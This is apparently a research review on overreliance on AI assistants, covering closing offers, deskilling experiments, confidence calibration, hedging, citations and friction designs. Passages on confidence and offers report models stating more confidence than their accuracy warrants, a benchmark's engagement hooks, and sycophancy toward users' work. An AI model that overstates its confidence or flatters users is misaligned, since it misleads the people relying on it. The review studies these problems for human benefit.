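### A whole letter in reply to a small question

The learner gives the assistant her letter and asks whether "I look forward to hear from you" is correct. It rewrites the entire letter, with the corrected verb near the end. She now has to search for the correction, but can paste in the whole rewrite in one step. Her own version also looks worse by comparison. The manager may lose time too, because if he asks which of two dates is right and gets a new draft, he has to read the whole thing again.

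Offers to do more probably encourage people to hand over more than they meant to, but the evidence is thin. Welzel and Vincent's experiment with outlines and full answers doesn't settle the question. Naveed and Fain forbade all four personas to rewrite participants' emails, and the emails still improved, which fits the idea that comments alone can be useful. But the study had no group that received a rewritten email and no group that revised without feedback, so some of the gain may have come simply from revising.

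### Offers to do the next step

Many assistants end an answer with an offer to do more, such as turning the advice into a letter. Users find this helpful, and they can type "yes" instead of writing a request. The offer also gives them an idea of what to ask for, and it comes when they might otherwise have resumed the work themselves.

Diefenbach and Ullrich argue that assistants always suggest a follow-up, whatever the user asks, and that a better design could end the conversation when there is nothing left to say. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI models, includes a category of "engagement hooks", such as unresolved threads that give the user a reason to return and calls to action like "Try it and let me know!" The tests measure how often models produce such lines, not how the lines affect people.

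No experiment appears to have measured whether a closing offer increases delegation. Sun and Wang's chatbot ended conversations in all four groups by asking whether the user had anything to add, so the study could not isolate the question's effect. There are decent reasons to expect that an offer increases delegation, since it reduces the user's effort and shows them something they can ask for. There are also decent reasons to think some offers are useful. The manager may not know that the assistant can compare the dates in a draft with those in a contract until it offers to.

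A company could test this cheaply, since companies already run similar experiments on details such as button colour. It could randomly end the same answers with no offer, an offer to do the next step, or an offer to comment after the user has done that step herself. It could then count how often people delegate the step and ask them a week later whether they were glad they did. Until such a test is run, offering to review a learner's work seems a safer default than offering to do it.

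### Describing the assistant differently

People's beliefs about an assistant, like its manner, may affect how attractive it is. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote two short texts, for example about a favourite food, while an AI suggested the next few words in grey. Three of the four groups first saw bar charts of the AI's supposed values, including how it ranked family, work and religion. The researchers took these from GPT-4o's answers to survey questions. They measured reliance as the share of the final text that came from suggestions.

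Reliance was 20% lower on average in the groups that saw the charts. Only one group differed reliably from the comparison group, with a share of 0.238 against 0.364. A chart showing both the AI's values and the participant's own worked no better than one showing only the AI's.

The study's evidence is weaker than its title implies. The group with the clear reduction in reliance answered a 15-question survey about their own values after writing, while the comparison group answered it before. The two groups that answered the survey first and then saw the charts make a fairer comparison, and they showed no reliable reduction. Perhaps the survey tired people, or made them think about values even without a chart. The main test also counted each person's two texts as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. Gao and colleagues measured whether people relied less, not whether they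 rejected the suggestions they should have, and most of the suggestions were neutral with respect to the values in the charts.

Giving the assistant a point of view uses a human trait to try to make people rely on it less. Cheng and Murthy (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, would mostly make assistants seem less human. They point out that chat windows borrow the turn-taking and blinking dots of messaging apps, so people write to a model as they would text a friend. Their alternatives include a music generator in the form of a boombox, a mechanical parrot that sits on the user's shoulder, and animations that show something of how the model produces an answer while the user waits for it. They also consider exaggerating the human likeness until it becomes uncomfortable. These ideas are meant as provocations for designers, and nobody has tested their effect on reliance.

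In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 participants read identical replies labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and were less inclined to consult it again, but its agreement swayed their judgement just as much. A program that looks like a boombox might therefore get fewer requests from the manager but still convince him when it tells him he is right.

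## How relying on AI affects later skill and persistence

A learner who has an AI assistant write a letter gets the letter but misses the practice of writing it. Missing one exercise hardly matters, and if the draft is good, delegating is the right choice when each task is judged on its own. Any harm comes later, when she has to write without the assistant or judge whether its draft is good enough.

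She may fail to build a skill, or lose one she had, because she doesn't practise it. She may also get used to letters taking ten seconds, so half an hour of her own work starts to feel long. Checking a draft takes much the same knowledge as writing one. In the earlier example, a 10-minute check was worthwhile if a right result was worth more than 125 minutes to her. If her skill fades and the same check catches only half as many errors, that threshold doubles to 250 minutes. It would then make sense for her to check fewer letters, which would give her even less practice.

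### Fractions with and without GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people that tested whether a few minutes of AI help affect what people can do straight afterwards. This is a different Liu from the one who studied chat logs.

In the first experiment, 354 Americans worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The model already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

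| Last problems, without AI | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions at all, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. But a person using GPT-5 could pass that test without being able to do fractions. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had the AI.

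The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. It also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples, which was removed when the other group lost the AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant, while the gap in skipping no longer was. The third experiment tested 201 people on reading questions like those in American college entrance tests, five with AI and three without, and both gaps were statistically significant.

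Liu and colleagues emphasise the skipping, which they take as a sign that AI help makes people less persistent. They suggest that seeing the AI finish a problem in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible. But even with skipped problems counted as wrong, the extra skipping can account for at most about half of each gap in solving. The rest came from people who tried a problem and got it wrong. These errors look like the result of ordinary lost practice, since one of the three final problems in both fraction experiments was an exact repeat of an earlier one that the comparison group had worked through by hand.

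Participants may also have skipped problems because they had just watched a computer do fractions and saw little point in doing three more by hand when they would be paid the same either way. Nobody tested them an hour later, so the experiments don't show that they had become less persistent in general.

### Answers and hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the participants who had AI how they had used it. The 61% who said they mainly used it to get answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who said they asked it for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the comparison group.

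These results don't show that hints are harmless. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the AI at all, solved 89% of the problems, against 77% for the comparison group, which had no assistant. Ignoring an assistant can't teach people more about fractions than not having one, so those who ignored it must have differed from the average in some way that the three easy problems did not pick up. The same may be true of those who asked for hints.

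In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the cost of requesting AI help with logic puzzles and found that participants asked more often when the cost was lower. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and those who had reasoned more on their own improved more. But the study randomised the cost of asking, not who asked, so these differences may simply reflect weaker solvers needing more help. Predictions based on people's performance with AI also overestimated how well they did without it, which is useful to know when judging learners by their assisted work.

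*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that the kind of help matters, because the researchers chose which kind each pupil got. According to PsyPost, the trial involved nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey, in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some pupils practised with a chatbot that resembled ordinary ChatGPT, some with a tutor built on the same model, GPT-4, but with instructions meant to protect learning, and some without AI.

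The plain chatbot raised grades on the practice problems by 48%, and the guarded tutor raised them by 127%. After losing access to the AI, pupils who had used the plain chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had never had it. The guarded tutor largely avoided this loss. Both versions looked successful during practice, which seems to have misled the pupils. Knowledge at Wharton, a magazine of the university where some of the researchers work, reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

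Practice grades more than doubled with the guarded tutor, but pupils' exam grades were roughly what they would have been with no AI. The tutor is often cited as proof that a well-designed assistant teaches, but this result is more modest than that.

### Programmers learning a new library

Adults also have to learn at work, usually with a deadline. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

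The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. They finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The score gap was largest on questions about finding bugs in code, perhaps because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. In an early pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

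| Pattern of use | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors, over and over | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

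The group without AI averaged 67%, according to *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. So the seven people who asked only about concepts learned about as much as people with no assistant, and took no longer. The 86% figure is promising, but it comes from only two people.

The four people in the slowest group spent half an hour on the tasks, sent the assistant between 5 and 15 messages, and learned the least. Effort alone apparently doesn't protect a skill if it goes into getting the assistant to solve the problem. But nobody assigned these four to work this way, so they may have been the weakest programmers, who would have scored badly anyway.

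### Understanding what the assistant made

People can also keep their general skills but not understand the specific work they are responsible for. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. One group used an AI agent, which carried out many steps with tools before reporting back and edited their code directly. The other group used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

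Students who used the agent built a more accurate game in less time, but scored much lower on questions about their own code, even though they could review each change. Those who pasted in the instructions and accepted edits automatically tended to understand least. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced games as good as those of students who knew a lot, so a teacher or employer could no longer tell from the game which students knew more. When all the students then had to add features without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better than the others, although they had started from better code.

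They still preferred the agent, though they admitted that they understood less. That preference is reasonable for a game nobody will open again, but less reasonable for code that someone will have to fix urgently when customers can't pay.

### Doctors after the AI is switched off

In most of these experiments, people failed to gain a skill. It would be more alarming if experts lost a skill they already had. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some hospitals use software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software is not a language-model assistant, but relying on it could also erode a doctor's skill.

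The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study had no random assignment, so changes in the patients or the season could also have contributed to the drop.

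Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. For experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before they used the software and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. That final share was not reliably different from the starting one once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

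This makes a large, general loss of skill less likely, though the figures for experienced doctors are still compatible with a fall to about 23%. Those doctors also found no more growths with the software than without it, so perhaps they had never relied on it much and had little to lose. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret, because they ended the study with over a year's more practice but no clear improvement. The software may have made them learn less than they otherwise would have, which a simple before-and-after comparison can't detect.

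### When less effort teaches more

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found that practising with AI can reduce people's effort without reducing what they learn. They taught 2,238 people five principles of clear professional writing, such as using fewer words. One group then practised by improving a badly written cover letter with an AI tool that rewrote text to follow those principles, another practised alone, and a third did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI.

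The AI group typed about a quarter as much during practice and spent slightly less time on it, but then wrote letters rated 0.38 standard deviations better than those of people who had practised alone. The advantage was just as large a day later. Independent judges, shown pairs of letters, chose the AI group's 54% of the time and those of people who had practised alone 50% of the time. This smaller difference may be the fairer measure, because the quality ratings were based on the same five principles the tool was designed to follow. In a separate experiment with 2,997 people, those who practised with AI also received higher ratings than those who got feedback from professional editors, but the judges were no more likely to offer them an interview.

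A further experiment suggests that the tool helped by giving people an example to learn from. Participants who only looked at a letter the AI had revised, without practicing further, improved as much as those who used the tool.

This does not contradict the fraction experiments. People can learn how to write their next letter from a revised one, but they can't learn how to add fractions from the answer 11/20. The comparison groups also differed. People working alone on fractions saw the correct solution after a mistake, so they could learn from their practice. People who practised letters alone got no feedback, and a day later they wrote no better than those who hadn't practised. AI help can therefore teach more than practice without feedback. That is a low bar, but such practice is probably common, because few people who write letters at work have an editor.

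The learner could take advantage of this by writing her own letter, reading the assistant's version, and then answering the next message without help. She would learn much less if she only sent the assistant's version.

### Grades and missing studies

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of records from a large American university that compared courses more and less exposed to AI. The study found no significant effect of ChatGPT's arrival on grades, and no difference in how well students felt they understood the material. One might expect to see such effects if AI were ruining students' skills on a large scale.

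Other universities have seen grades rise. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) describes work by Hausman and colleagues on about 36,000 students in Israel, where grades rose by roughly 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses assessed mainly by take-home work. At an American university studied by Chirikov, the share of A grades rose by about 13 percentage points.

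None of this is strong evidence about skill, because a take-home essay measures what a student can do with AI, and her grade can stay level or rise while she learns less. But the null result counts against the more dramatic predictions, since at least some of those courses presumably had supervised exams.

Kewenig and colleagues also warn that publication bias and differences in method make any overall verdict on AI and learning premature. The bias could run in either direction, because journals are more likely to publish a study if it finds that a new tool helps students or that a popular one harms them than if it finds that a chatbot made no difference. The average effect in nudge studies shrank a great deal after correction for publication bias, and the effects of AI on learning may well do the same.

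### What to practise and what to let go

AI use most clearly harms later skill when people take finished answers to problems they are still learning to solve. Asking about a concept, or studying a good example before trying again, seems to do little harm and sometimes helps. This distinction is better supported than any claim about AI use in general, because the guarded-tutor and cover-letter studies were both randomised.

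How long the harm lasts is much less certain. Liu and colleagues detected it after 10 to 15 minutes of use, but they tested people immediately. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most research on AI-assisted decisions covers single sessions. If people have only missed practice on a dozen fraction problems, they can make it up by solving a dozen. But if their expectations of effort have shifted, each delegation makes the next more tempting, and the loss could grow for years. To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment would have to follow people for months, ideally testing them occasionally without AI.

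People have to decide which skills to keep, and trying to keep all of them is a poor choice. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, recommends limiting AI help on problems that are suitably challenging for the learner and allowing it freely elsewhere. This is sensible advice for someone who wants the skill. Whether a skill is worth having depends on whether the person will have to work without the assistant, whether she needs the skill to catch serious errors, whether other skills build on it, and whether she enjoys having it.

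Liu and colleagues note that a child who can't do fractions will struggle with algebra, even though fractions seem like an obvious thing to leave to a machine. An adult who has finished with algebra can let them go. Similarly, the manager can get worse at writing polite openings without much harm, but he needs to remember what he promised the client so that he notices when a draft contains a different promise.

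It is less clear whether programmers should keep the skill of finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin want them to keep it because people must supervise the code AI writes. That reason is good when a fault could empty someone's bank account, but weak for a hobby website.

The manager may not know which of his skills he is losing, since his letters look as good as ever. He could check by writing one reply a month without AI. If it takes him twice as long as it used to and he doesn't mind, he was probably right to let that skill fade.

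## Confidence statements, sources and explanations

A manager who remembers what he promised a client can catch a wrong promise in an AI assistant's draft, but only if he checks for it, and he doesn't have time to check every draft. To rely on the assistant selectively, he needs to know how likely each draft is to be wrong and where the errors are likely to be.

In the earlier example, a 10-minute check raised the chance of a right result from 0.90 to 0.98, so it caught four out of five errors. If it always catches that share, and a right result is worth 60 minutes of his time, the check is worth doing only when the chance of an error is above about 21%. For a letter where a right result is worth 300 minutes, the threshold is about 4%. Knowing where to look shortens the check, which lowers both thresholds.

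### Between the model and the reader

A model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to an answer, which software can often read but users don't normally see. Its expressed confidence is what its words convey, whether through "I'm fairly sure", a figure such as 90% or an unqualified statement. Users then form their own impression of how likely the answer is to be right. For example, an assistant might assign a 55% probability to a deadline of 3 March and 40% to 3 May, but write "The deadline is 3 March" and leave the user almost certain of that date.

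An assistant's confidence is calibrated when the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other confidence level.

| | Stated confidence | Messages | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Assistant B | 96% | 75 | 72 | 3 |
| Assistant B | 32% | 25 | 8 | 17 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B's figures help the manager decide which messages to check. Each of A's messages has a 20% chance of an error, and an error loses him 60 minutes, so checking one never quite saves him time. With B he can check the 25 doubtful messages and send the rest. The checks take 250 minutes and catch about 14 errors, which would have lost him about 816 minutes. B has what Lee and See call resolution, and A has none. Researchers often measure resolution as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence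 than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and B scores about 0.88.

Current models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average but were 79% accurate, with a wider gap on harder questions. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), all eight models tested were overconfident on the MMMU-Pro benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 by 10.1 points and others by up to 59.6. But GPT-5 was slightly underconfident on the clinical questions in *When Confidence Fails* (2026), and in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence was off by about 7 points on average, compared with 5 for the one human who took the test.

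A company could correct confidence figures that are uniformly too high, but if an assistant gives every answer the same figure, no correction to it can show which answers are more reliable. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its confidence figures fell between 90% and 100%, so it resembled assistant A, except that its figures were too high. Claude Fable 5's figures varied more and were close to calibrated, apart from mild overconfidence when the evidence was buried.

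It is also unclear what the stated figure measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), four models gave an answer with a confidence figure and later decided whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The figure predicted that decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in their own answers than in the same answers supplied by the user. Someone who wants a second opinion on a draft the model wrote might therefore do better to paste it into a new conversation as her own work, though sycophancy tends to make models too favorable to a user's work.

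### How much of it reaches the reader

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's internal confidence its answers and explanations convey to people. They showed 301 participants 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

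The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the measure, where random guessing scores 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. They also considerably overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Readers' confidence followed the wording, but it also rose with length. Readers were most confident after long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), less confident after short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident after a bare statement of confidence. The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement).

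Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and readers' estimates in these cases were much closer to the truth. This was a simulation on existing data, so nobody has shown that an assistant built to hedge this way would do as well. Even in the matched cases, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They could better tell which answers to doubt, but had only their own knowledge to help them choose a different one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

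Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with models from 2026. The overestimate would probably be smaller now. The questions were chosen to include many doubtful answers, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a reader who believes everything it says overestimates its accuracy by only 5 percentage points. She could well still have trouble picking out the wrong 5%, since a better model's mistakes are no less fluent.

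### "I'm not sure, but"

Small changes in wording can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". (The percentages listed are all multiples of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 responses.)

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in a setting closer to real use. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine, adapted from what Microsoft's Copilot in Bing produced in July 2023. Half the answers were right. One of these three groups saw no hedges. The other two saw them on a random half of the answers, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...")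 and the other impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

People gave the right answer 63.9% of the time when the AI didn't hedge, 67.9% when it used impersonal hedges and 72.8% when it used first-person hedges. Only the first-person group differed reliably from the group without hedges. The group with no AI did best, at 74.2%, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

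Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. They may be right, but the two hedged groups did not differ reliably in accuracy. The groups did differ in how much they wanted to use the system, averaging 2.91 on a five-point scale with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones.

Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group shows what a hedge gains and what it costs.

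| Participants who answered correctly | Answer without a hedge | Answer with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First person, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First person, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge gained 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lost 3.0 when it was right, so on average it helps if the answer has less than about a 74% chance of being right. The impersonal hedge gained 15.2 points and lost 11.7, so its limit is about 57%. These limits are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. Randomly placed hedges could therefore help in this experiment, but they would do harm in an assistant that is usually right, where hedges need to be placed on the doubtful answers to be useful.

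It also helps if people can check an answer elsewhere. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Steyvers's participants had no other source to check, which may be why better-placed doubt did not improve their answers.

### Numbers and red words

People disagree about what a confidence percentage means, even though it looks more exact than "I'm not sure". In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a confidence figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

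Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. On average, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. So even with a label such as "30%", people thought the answer was more accurate than not. The study measured impressions of a single screenshot, and people with something at stake might take the label more seriously.

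A single confidence score for a whole answer doesn't show readers which parts to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested displays with more detail. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Each of the other groups saw either a single score, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on words to which the model had given a low probability.

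Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no reliable differences. The red shading made people agree with the AI more often (73.0% against 67.4%), and the diagram made them search the web less. Perhaps shading a few words red makes the rest look verified. The shading also reflects word probability, which readers are unlikely to expect. A word can have a low probability because the model had several good ways to phrase the sentence, and a false date can have a high probability.

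### Why explanations persuade

Explaining an AI's answer does not necessarily help people spot its mistakes, even though they can see the reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a well-known early test in which people worked on tasks from three datasets with an AI about as accurate as they were. Together, the people and the AI were more accurate than either was alone. Adding explanations did not increase this gain, because they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

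For a later experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain why the right answer was correct, then why the wrong one was, and got a fluent paragraph each time. An explanation is evidence for an answer only if it is more likely to appear when the answer is right than when it is wrong. If an assistant can produce an equally good-looking paragraph either way, the paragraph's existence isn't evidence that the answer is right, and the reader has to find something in it that she can test.

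The 308 participants each answered eight two-choice questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The AI was right on half of them. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| Participants who answered correctly | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
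| AI wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations again raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, while sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. At these acceptance rates, users given both would be right more often than users given only sources if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, and more often than users given only explanations at any accuracy. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, users given both would be right about 74% of the time, compared with 69% for sources alone and 90% for someone who accepted every answer. Rejecting right answers can therefore do more harm than accepting wrong ones, though people would presumably learn to trust such an AI more than these participants did.

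Explanations help when they contain something the reader can check with little effort, as the line through the maze did in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported a yes answer to the question about Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for the country and about 430 million for the continent. When the explanation contradicted itself, participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent, but they still went along with the wrong answer about 70% of the time. The contradictions arose by accident on particular questions, so other features of those questions may explain some of the difference.

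### Links that few people open

Links let readers check a claim, but they also make it look already checked. In the same experiment, participants opened at least one source in only 26% of the tasks that offered them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

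People open sources more often when someone is watching. In a preliminary study, the rate was 64% among 16 people who thought aloud for a researcher while using ChatGPT. People whose browsing Pew Research Center recorded clicked a cited source on only 1% of visits to pages with a Google summary. Self-reports are also no substitute for click counts. In the hedging experiment, Kim and colleagues recorded clicks on links in 31% to 35% of cases, but participants said their own reading of the linked sources had informed 64% to 72% of their answers. One participant explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

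Opening a source seems to help, though less than one might expect. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't open them, and 19.5% if they had none. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway. These links were also unusually good, since they were all real and relevant. One of Warren's interviewees had followed an AI's links to websites that didn't exist, and such links make an assistant seem credible without giving its users anything to check.

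Several of Warren's interviewees wanted the relevant excerpt beside the claim so they could see which part came from the source. An excerpt can still mislead if it omits the sentence that follows, so the assistant should also link to the full text.

### The warning under the chat box

Most assistants also permanently display a warning that AI can make mistakes. It takes little space and may be useful to new users. Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. But because the same warning appears under every answer, it can only make people more suspicious of all answers equally. In the earlier example, that would recover at most 2 of the 10 points lost by the user who scored 82 out of 100.

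A warning attached to a doubtful claim can address the other 8, provided the model is less confident in that claim than in the rest. Unmarked claims might then seem safe, as may have happened with the red shading, but the hedging experiment gives little sign of this. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people who saw impersonal hedges on other answers were right 32.8% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. In the first-person group the figure was 43.6%, so hedges on some answers may have made people more careful with all of them.

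A more serious objection is that people will learn to ignore frequent hedges, or will reject correct answers because of them. Badly placed hedges do lead people to reject correct answers, since impersonal hedges lowered scores by 11.7 points when the answer was right. It is also plausible that people would learn to ignore frequent hedges, as they do other automated warnings that often give false alarms. Neither of Kim's experiments could test this, because participants saw only eight answers in a single session, and an office worker may see that many in a morning.

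Both parts of the objection support hedging rarely, and less often as assistants improve. Assistant B hedged on 25 of 100 messages, and 17 of those 25 were wrong, so its warnings were worth reading. If it came to make only 3 errors in 100 messages and still hedged on 25, at least 22 of the warnings would be false alarms, and a sensible manager would stop reading them. The right number of warnings also depends on the stakes. A 10% chance of error is well above the threshold for checking the 300-minute letter but well below the threshold for checking the everyday message, so a program that can distinguish the two could warn only about the letter.

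A hedge is also more useful when it is specific. If the assistant writes "I may be wrong about this", the manager has to reread the whole draft or ignore the warning, and he will probably ignore it. If it writes "Your last two messages give different delivery dates, and I used the later one", he knows where to look and can settle the matter in ten seconds. Even if the assistant chose the right date, the false alarm has taken very little of his time.

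## Friction: asking users for effort before they get or accept an answer

Friction is effort, delay or limits that designers add on purpose to change how people use a tool. For example, when the assistant warns the manager that two messages give different delivery dates, he can still press "Send" without reading the warning. A designer could instead make him choose the date before the button works. Friction should reduce overreliance because it makes accepting an answer less convenient relative to checking it or working alone. But it also slows down people who were already relying on the assistant sensibly.

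### Cognitive forcing functions

Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to keep doctors from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgements and make people reason at the moment of deciding. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on people receiving AI advice.

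The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, 75% of which were right. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. The forcing functions required them to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

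| Picking the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance, but much of it remained, and in cases the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. On the stricter measure, which also counted the choice of replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

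Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the table implies that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. If those rough figures hold, forcing functions raise overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. A good assistant handling routine email should be wrong less often than that.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The three forcing functions did not differ reliably from one another in ratings or results, and people liked them only slightly less than the ordinary designs (3.62 against 3.78 on a five-point scale, which could be due to chance). People who liked and trusted the system more did tend to do worse when it was wrong, but someone who trusts an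 AI will probably both rate it highly and follow its mistakes, whatever the design.

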